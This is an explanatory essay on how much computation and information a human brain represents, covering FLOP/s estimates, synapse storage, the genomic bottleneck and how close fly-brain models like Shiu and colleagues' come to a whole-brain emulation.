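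The last method estimates computation from how quickly the brain moves information. AI Impacts treats each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Engineers also measure supercomputers this way. Eight top machines performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and at that ratio the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In a looser comparison, Christiano judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

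The ratio of arithmetic to communication is a property of computers, and it changes over time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same interval. If steps per second grew at the same rate as those connections, applying the same method to machines ten years newer would produce an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s about 45 times as high.

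### Carlsmith's conclusion and what supports it

| Method | Estimate for the human brain (FLOP/s) | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, neurons and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | simple neuron models are enough |
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 | the retina only detects edges and motion |
| Retina, deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | the networks are not wasteful |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | how much of the cortex recognises images |
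| Energy | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | the brain erases bits as computers do |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | the brain resembles a supercomputer |
| Communication, Christiano | at most 10^14 | the brain resembles a V100 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus among them.

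The estimates overlap partly because they share inputs. Carlsmith lists earlier estimates, from Ralph Merkle's in 1989 to Max Tegmark's in 2017, made by multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate. They range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different values for those two numbers. If this method is wrong, all of them are wrong. The AI Impacts estimate uses the same count of spikes at synapses. The visual cortex and retina estimates are more independent, as is Eric Drexler's from 2019, which compares the brain with systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. Drexler also arrived at about 10^15.

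Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which used a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, drew on Carlsmith's work, so its figure is not further confirmation. A later paper that gives 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain adds evidence only if it reports a new measurement or count.

The estimate is easier to confirm than to refute. An AI system that could do every cognitive task a person can while running at 10^15 FLOP/s would show that 10^15 is enough, but if a system at that speed failed, its software might be the reason. Computers of that speed already exist. In 2020 a V100 chip performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s for xAI's Colossus cluster with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 10^15 per chip. At peak speed, a hundred H100s would reach the top of Carlsmith's main range, and a million would reach 10^21.

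### Simulating the mechanisms

Simulating a brain is a different problem, and estimates of the computation it requires vary much more widely. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain. The low end is for simulations whose basic units are groups of neurons. Carlsmith cites a higher figure from the same roadmap, 10^43 FLOP/s, for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. The range is wide because the roadmap covers many levels of detail, and better measurements of the brain's size or firing rate would barely narrow it.

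At a workshop on brain emulation in 2007, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model that also tracks the chemicals in each cell, at 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants were mostly already interested in emulation, so their view may not represent that of neuroscientists in general. Carlsmith also notes that the figure of 10^18 doesn't fit the roadmap's method. The roadmap's inputs are 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse per step and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s.

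Zanichelli and colleagues estimated brain computation in 2025 by counting the operations in two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades. The other uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form lasting memories. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a machine would need to match an animal's abilities.

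For a mouse, the count is 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for all 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise this as about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 FLOP/s). The count almost certainly assumes that the simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex have about 4,000 synapses each, and updating every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds would take at least 40 million FLOP/s per neuron.

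Scaling the mouse figures up to 86 billion neurons gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain, around the top of Carlsmith's main range. This agreement is weak evidence for either estimate, because both come from multiplying published operation counts for similar neuron models by the number of cells.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

A single modern chip can do arithmetic fast enough to simulate the mouse brain but doesn't have enough memory to hold the simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, or 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. Synapses take up most of this, since a neuron's 4,000 synapses need 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest chips available in 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to eight of them.

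The mismatch is greater for a human brain. Storing one four-byte number for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 0.4 to 4 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,400 to 14,000 Blackwell Ultras. At one FLOP per spike, a single chip might handle the arithmetic at those synapses. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a human-scale simulation in the 2000s, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. A team led by Lu used 14,000 graphics processors for a human-scale model in 2024.

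The speed of memory is a problem as well as its capacity. When a spike arrives, the processor has to fetch the synapse's strength from memory to do perhaps one addition. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, or some 800 billion four-byte numbers. At one addition per number, it would use less than a thousandth of its peak arithmetic speed. AI systems avoid much of this waste by fetching a block of numbers once and using it for many inputs, but a simulation of one brain has only one stream of input.

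The gap between supercomputers' arithmetic speed and their memory has been widening for decades. Japan's Earth Simulator performed 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2004 and had 10 terabytes of memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes. Arithmetic speed grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines, while memory grew only 540-fold.

When a model is spread over thousands of chips, spikes also have to travel between them. To run as fast as a living brain, a simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has to exchange spikes between chips 10,000 times a second. A delay in one connection can hold up every other chip. A 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory speed and communication delays were key limits for every type of neuron model it tested.

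Event-driven simulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive, which can cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more. It saves less when many neurons fire at once, and it suits Hodgkin–Huxley neurons poorly because their voltages change continuously. Some chips are event-driven by design, including those in Intel's Hala Point system. Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons, more than ten times as many as a mouse, but only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron. Synapses take up most of the memory, and in this respect the system is much less like a brain than its neuron count suggests.

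### Whether a conversion exists at all

Every estimate here is open to the objection that brains don't perform floating-point operations, so there may be no correct number of FLOP/s to assign to a brain.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks asking how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which makes little sense unless you say what the bricks are supposed to do. "Equivalent to the brain" could mean the fewest FLOP/s that could perform the brain's tasks, but studying one brain won't reveal that number. It could mean the fewest that could perform them in a brain-like way, but that requires deciding how brain-like is enough. Or it could mean the fewest for which engineers could realistically find working software, which depends as much on how they search for it as on the brain.

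He replies that he doesn't need an equivalent. If 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, so are 200,000, and neither number has to be the steel bridge's equivalent in bricks. In the same way, two methods can give 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s without contradicting each other, since both amounts may be enough.

This answers the objection for arithmetic, but memory remains a difficulty. In principle, a machine that stored the right response to every possible input would need almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith rules this out by assuming that the machine has enough memory to make full use of its arithmetic, but not an absurd amount. He grants that less extreme trade-offs between memory and arithmetic could also complicate his estimates. A claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough is therefore incomplete without a specified amount of memory.

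## Estimating how much information it takes to specify a brain

How much information a machine needs at the start depends on whether it has to copy an adult brain or learn as a child does. A copy needs everything the adult brain has stored, which is probably hundreds of thousands of gigabytes. A machine that learns needs only a design for a brain that can learn, plus memory to fill later. The human genome, which carries the inherited part of that design, holds less than one gigabyte.

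### Bits per synapse

Most estimates for the adult brain assume that it stores memories in the strengths of its synapses. The total information is then the number of synapses times the number of bits each can hold. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, small bulbs on the dendrite, and stronger synapses have larger spines. In rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, the team looked for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's size.

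In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two spine heads were nearly identical. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3% of the mean, whereas the largest spine in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then asked how many sizes fit into that range if an observer must assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring sizes 69% of the time. That takes steps of about 17%:

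number of sizes = ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26

bits per synapse = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7

The 69% is a convention, but a stricter 76% still gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A bigger limitation is that the sample is small and comes from one brain region in one species. The formula also treats all 26 sizes as equally common, which they aren't, so the average synapse holds somewhat less than 4.7 bits. But measurement errors may hide finer differences, and Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum.

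Measuring a synapse's strength this precisely takes many spikes, because synapses often fail to release any transmitter. If a synapse responds to one spike in ten, averaging out the randomness to estimate its strength within 8.3% takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second.

### The cost of recording the wiring

Specifying a brain requires recording which neurons each synapse joins, as well as the synapse's strength. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates that identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. The wiring therefore takes far more information to specify than the strengths.

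| What the description records | Bits per synapse | Total for 10^14 synapses | Total for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4.7 | 59 terabytes | 590 terabytes |
| Target neuron | 37 | 460 terabytes | 4,600 terabytes |
| Both | 41.7 | 520 terabytes | 5,200 terabytes |

The description can be shortened to about 28 bits per target, because the order in which a neuron's 1,000 targets are listed doesn't matter. Nearby targets take even less information to specify, since picking one of the nearest million neurons takes only 20 bits. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) likewise finds that networks with mostly local connections take less information to describe than networks with many long-range ones.

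*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard, 2023) measured how far real connectomes compress. For a fly larva's brain with 110,140 connections, the best description took 149,521 fewer bits than one that treated the connections as random, a saving of 1.4 bits per connection. A random network of that size and density takes about 7.7 bits per connection, so the saving is only about 18%. The method accounts for neurons with many connections, pairs that connect both ways and recurring patterns of three to five neurons, but it ignores cell types and positions. A description that used those too might save much more.

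### Why published totals disagree

Published estimates for the human brain range from about 10^9 bytes to nearly 10^19, mostly because they count different things. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* estimates 10^9 to 10^10 bytes from the number of neurons, or roughly one bit per neuron. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013) estimates about 10^16 bits (10^15 bytes) from the number of synapses, but it assumes 10^16 synapses, ten times the upper figure in the table.

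The highest figure, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025). Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons and based their estimate on the many patterns of activity that such groups can settle into. This assumes that the brain uses those patterns as its memory, which their simulations can't show.

Estimates based on counting synapses can still differ in what they record about each one. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) compares descriptions that give only which neurons and terminals a synapse joins with ones that add its position, and ones that add both its position and size. Raw images of the tissue take far more storage space than any of these descriptions.

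Some differences come from mistakes. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, cites Bartol and colleagues for "4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they found 26 states, which is 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits.

A brain may also be able to recall much less than its synapses could store. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* notes that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper limit on what a network can store and retrieve. In one model in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, new memories gradually overwrite old ones, and the information stored grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses store ten times as much. Someone copying a brain would still have to record all the synapses, unless they knew which differences between them matter.

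### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

A newborn has no adult memories, so the instructions for growing its brain can be much shorter. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to record. The whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

In 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used this calculation to argue that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. According to a press report quoted in the biologist P. Z. Myers's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil put the genome at 800 million bytes and estimated that removing its repetitions would leave 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, later a co-author of the study by Bartol and colleagues, reportedly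 agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

Myers replied that the genome is only data, and that the program is development, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. Biologists couldn't learn what RHEB does from its sequence alone, so they had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins.

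Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, but was responding to people who thought a comparable machine would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain repeats its parts, with one module of four neuron types occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, argued that the amount of information that starts a process doesn't limit the complexity of what follows, just as counting the transistors in a chip doesn't show how much information went into the software that runs on it.

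Myers's general claim is too strong, because the inputs to a process do limit the information in its outcome, as long as we count all of them. A short recipe can produce a very intricate result, but that result can always be described by giving the recipe and everything else that went into it. Kurzweil counted only the genome, leaving out the working cell that reads it, the chemistry the cell relies on, chance events and experience. According to *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), even the brain's basic design depends on experience, because the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language.

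The chip analogy is a good reason not to apply the genome's limit to an adult brain, since software comes from outside the chip much as experience comes from outside the genome. It is a weaker objection to a claim about the brain's starting design. Myers also says that each pyramidal neuron is unique in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. If those differences come from chance, many versions must work, as with the worm's wiring, and a designer need not specify any particular one. If they come from experience, a machine that learns could acquire them too.

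Kurzweil is right at least that nobody has to specify a learning brain connection by connection. The inherited part of its design is small, even if we reject his guesses about compression and use the full 750 megabytes.

We can learn much less from Kurzweil's argument about how hard the design is to find. There are about 2^200,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes, and we could know that one of them would work without knowing which. Evolution found the genome by testing vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. A short description can also take a lot of computation to use, since growing a brain from its genome on a computer would mean simulating the chemistry of billions of cells. Kurzweil's million lines of code might replace that chemistry with something simpler, but a programmer would first have to know which parts of the chemistry the brain needs.

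### The genomic bottleneck

Zador draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. Listing the targets of 10^14 synapses takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. (He says "at least six orders of magnitude", which slightly overstates it.) The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections and must encode rules for making them. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that the genome also has to encode how the brain learns. That leaves only part of the genome for the wiring rules.

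This limit doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, and a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes only about 91,000.

Zador thinks inherited wiring explains how animals can do so much soon after birth. Deer mice, for instance, dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when foster mothers of another species raise them. He also suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it favours general rules over details that suit only one situation. He notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which he takes as a sign that ours could have been larger. But a lungfish's brain surely doesn't take 40 times as much information to build, so counting base pairs gives only an upper limit on the useful information in a genome.

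This arithmetic shows that the brain must grow from rules, but it doesn't show how well a network built from compact rules can work. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network without further training.

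| Task | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the team reports that performance was close to the trained level at only 4.9-fold compression and declined modestly beyond that.

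The rebuilt networks started at a higher level but didn't learn faster. Compression sometimes helped with a new task. When the team increased gravity by 50%, the compressed cheetah adapted faster than an uncompressed one, which had learned odd gaits such as sliding on its back. But a network rebuilt for digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections.

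*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) used rules closer to biology. A neuron's position determines which simulated genes it expresses, and the interactions between two neurons' genes set the strength of their connection. The network scored above 80% on the digits with about 4,000-fold compression. However, a control that built its connections from random patterns did about as well with the same number of adjustable parameters, so the high score may be due mainly to the easiness of the task rather than to the gene-like rules. On CIFAR-10, another of the paper's networks reached only 52.5%, slightly above the 50.6% of an ordinary network with as many parameters.

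More recent work extends the idea to networks with memory. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) generated the connections between identical modules in a network that had to remember up to 40 digits. They could reconstruct the generated connections to 90% accuracy from two to six basic patterns, compared with more than 25 for directly trained connections. When the modules were small, the generated networks also better withstood random changes to their connections. Some of the generating networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a simulated genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones, although the two groups also differed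 in how they set connection strengths.

Real development is less exact than most of these methods. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass specified only the probability that one type of neuron connects to another. By evolving those probabilities, they obtained networks of spiking neurons that could control movement without having learned to.

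These compression ratios are all far below the brain's 600,000, but a larger network may allow a higher ratio. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because a 37-bit label is enough to distinguish 10^11 of them. This does not show that such a small network could encode useful behaviour. Their experiments also supplied each neuron's label, whereas a growing brain has to give each cell its identity through chemistry.

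### What a better estimate would be worth

A better estimate of how much information it takes to specify a brain would be an unusual milestone, because researchers could narrow the uncertainty about how hard a brain is to copy or design without having to build any part of one. They could produce the estimate whether AGI was near or far off, so the fact that they had done so would give almost no evidence about timing. The value they found might still change someone's view of the difficulty.

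If human synapses turned out to hold 2 bits instead of 4.7, the information needed to record both strength and target would fall only slightly, from 41.7 to 39 bits per synapse. Being able to predict most of a mammal's wiring from cell types and positions would matter much more. People copying a brain could then measure fewer connections directly, and people designing a learning machine would have wiring rules to try, not just an upper limit on how long those rules can be.

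## Judging whether a simulation counts as an emulation

Several teams have now combined a connectome with a neuron model and run the result as a model of a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 definition of an emulation doesn't specify the level of detail, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether a particular model qualifies until they agree on a level and how to check the model at that level.

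### Seven scales and a minimum

Zanichelli and colleagues turn the condition about internal causes into seven scales with four levels each.

| Scale | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | artificial or random | simple statistical rules | complex rules or a partial map | complete map with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | small circuit | one or more brain areas | about the whole brain | about the whole body |
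| Cell types | one | basic, such as excitatory and inhibitory | some subclasses | diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | none | limited, such as short-term changes | more extensive | full, with connections growing and disappearing |
| Neuron detail | not defined | non-spiking artificial units | point neurons | compartmental models |
| Neuromodulation | none | one modulator | several interacting | interacting systems with feedback |
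| Timing | none or very coarse | hundreds of milliseconds or slower | fast enough for spikes | microseconds or faster |

Other scales describe outputs, such as how complex the behaviour is, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and whether the model can learn over seconds, days or years.

The web edition of the State of Brain Emulation Report defines a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that includes approximately all the brain's neurons, follows an accurate map of its synapses, represents a diversity of cell types, uses at least point neurons and runs at the timescale of spikes. The definition doesn't include plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model that can't learn and has no dopamine could qualify. That is a low bar, considering that worms mostly lost the ability to steer by smell when one neuron stopped supplying tyramine. Zanichelli and colleagues regard a model that meets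 the minimum only as a candidate for an accurate emulation.

Schons, who led the same project, uses a much stricter standard in his guide for newcomers. He says a biologically faithful emulation needs compartmental neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting modulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. The choice of standard matters for forecasts. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could be three to eight years away. A fly model that met the minimum standard in 2030 might still fall far short of Schons's.

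The rule for calling a model "whole-brain" has also changed, from 90% of the brain's neurons in the full report to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the web edition.

### How the fly brain model works

The best-tested candidate is a model of the fruit fly's brain by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It contains 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, wired according to the FlyWire map of a female fly. Each connection gets a strength calculated from the map:

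strength = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign of each connection comes from software that predicts which transmitter each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if the software predicted that more than half of its sending sites release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group therefore includes the about 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act as modulators.

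When a neuron spikes, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds the connection's strength to a variable g in the receiving neuron. With time in milliseconds, the receiving neuron follows

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

where v is its voltage in millivolts. It rests at −52 and spikes at −45. Since g fades four times as fast as the voltage responds, one incoming spike raises the voltage by at most 16% of the connection's strength. A connection of 20 synapses has a strength of 5.5 millivolts and raises the voltage by about 0.9, so a resting neuron needs nine such inputs at once to fire. A single spike could make it fire only through a connection of about 160 synapses.

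Shiu and colleagues took almost every number in these equations from earlier fly research and used the same values for every neuron. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, choosing it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built in and can't count as a successful prediction, but they didn't tune the model to get the other results.

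### What experiments confirmed

To find out which neurons matter for feeding, the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, then activated or silenced other neurons one at a time and checked how MN9 responded. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9.

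A larger test used 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9. When the team used light to activate each type in living flies, 10 of those 11 made the flies extend the proboscis, and so did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not activate MN9. The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused extension, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's success in finding 10 of those 14 with only one false positive is more informative.

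Shiu and colleagues also made predictions that went against an earlier suggestion that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it responding to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could stop it completely. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

Grooming was a harder test because it uses different neurons, and the team did not retune the model for it. When they stimulated 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model, it identified the main cell types already known to make a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to the neuron aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite aBN1, although one would expect both to excite it from the synapse counts alone. Calcium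 imaging confirmed the prediction. Based on the model, three inhibitory neurons may block the second group, but the team had not yet tested that explanation.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106-type test, which included many easy negatives, the figure was 84%. Nearly all of the 164 were yes-or-no predictions, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

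The model's errors tend to come from things it leaves out. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not activate MN9. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and in the living brain it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and a silent neuron can't be inhibited any further. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which probably signals with peptides that the model doesn't include. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make peptides impaired feeding much as silencing Usnea did.

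Changing the tuned strength by 30% in either direction lowered accuracy only to between 85% and 88%. The assumption that glutamate always inhibits mattered more. When the team made it excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

### Scoring the fly model

The levels below apply the seven scales to the model's published description. They are not Zanichelli and colleagues' own ratings.

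| Scale | What the model has | Level | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | synapses from the FlyWire map, no gap junctions | 3, or 2 on a strict reading | yes |
| Share of neurons | 127,400 of the 139,255 in the finished map (91%) | 2 | under the 90% rule, but not the 95% rule |
| Cell types | excitatory and inhibitory, otherwise identical | 1 | probably not |
| Plasticity | none | 0 | not required |
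| Neuron detail | leaky integrate-and-fire | 2 | yes |
| Neuromodulation | none | 0 | not required |
| Timing | individual spikes | 2 | yes |

The level for connectivity is debatable because level 3 requires verified synapses, and software detected most of the synapses in the map. Rebuilding the model from the finished map would easily fix the shortfall in neurons. Cell types are a bigger problem. The map distinguishes thousands of them, but the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, and researchers haven't measured most of the differences. Under the newer definition, the model falls just short of a minimal emulation. Shiu co-wrote the report, so the stricter 95% rule counts against his own work.

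The scales don't account for the grooming result. It is some of the best evidence that the model works for the right reasons, because the team tuned the model on sugar and it made correct predictions about touch. However, even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the model's neurons, or 0.4%. The experiments support the claim that the model roughly emulates parts of two circuits at the level of point neurons. They provide very little evidence about the other 99% of the brain, or about anything that depends on learning, hunger or mood.

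### A model trained on a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, handled the unmeasured properties differently. Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determined which neurons connect and the relative strength of connections between the same two cell types. That left 734 unknown numbers, which set each type's resting voltage and response speed, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

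They found those numbers by training the network to estimate motion in short film clips, using methods that train artificial neural networks. The training used no recordings of neural activity, so they could test the trained networks against 26 published studies of the real neurons. The most basic test was whether each cell type responds more to light or to dark. Experiments had settled this for 32 types, and the networks' median prediction was correct for all of them. The networks also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of motion, and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

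Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the networks still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but direction poorly. Trained networks did poorly overall when their wiring specified which cell types connect but not which individual neurons do.

The team trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, and not all of them reached the same solution. One type of T4 neuron prefers upward motion in real flies. In one group of networks it also preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average task error, at 5.297, but the downward group's error was only 0.4% higher, at 5.316. A network in the downward group performs the task almost as well as a correct one but uses a different mechanism, so it simulates motion detection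 without emulating it, and its task error would hardly reveal this. Recording from that type of T4 neuron in a living fly is enough to rule out the downward group, which also corrects the predictions for two of the neurons that feed into that type.

Shiu and colleagues didn't train their model, so its successes come mostly from the wiring and the predicted transmitters. They also didn't need to know what a circuit is for. But they had no way to compensate for properties that nobody has measured. Lappalainen and colleagues could infer such properties, but only for a circuit whose task they already knew and could write down as a training goal. Nobody could write down a single task for a fly's whole brain. Lappalainen and colleagues' method also works best when each neuron connects to few others. In artificial networks whose true activity was known, the correlation between predicted and true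 activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed. When 80% existed, it was 0.38 unless the team also had estimates of the connections' strengths.

The visual model also shows a weakness in the scales. It scores higher than the whole-brain model on cell types but gets only level 1 for neuron detail, because its neurons don't spike. Adding spikes would raise its score but make it less accurate, because many of the real neurons in that part of the fly don't spike either.

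### Large models and fast chips

Other projects have aimed mainly for size. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with the goal of building a digital simulation of a rodent's brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with related goals and roughly €1 billion over ten years. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, one with 4.2 million neurons. A rat has some 210 million neurons, about three times as many as a mouse, so that model covered around 2% of the brain.

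In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Researchers have mapped only about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in full detail, so nearly all the connections in a model of that size have to be inferred. A smaller 2020 model of mouse visual cortex, with 52,000 neurons, also used inferred connections, but its builders adjusted them until the firing matched recordings from living mice.

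The human-scale model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors took about 120 seconds to simulate one second, mainly because communication between the processors was slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such runs as feasibility tests with simplified neurons. The runs show that the hardware can handle that many units, but nobody has a human connectome to wire the model with or a recording of a whole human brain to compare it to.

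Engineers have also put the fly's connectome on specialized hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the FlyWire brain onto 12 Intel Loihi 2 chips, which are designed to pass spikes between simple artificial neurons. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) fitted the male fly's brain and nerve cord onto a single low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The table uses Ye's comparison of such systems and Schons's figure for the human-scale run.

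| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Seconds to simulate one second | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale | tens of billions | about 14,000 graphics processors | 120 | inferred |
| Cortex (2018) | up to 2.6 billion | 1 FPGA | 1 | repeating pattern |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | ordinary processor | 4.4 to 14 | measured |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054 to 5.8 | measured |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 1 FPGA | 0.87 | measured |

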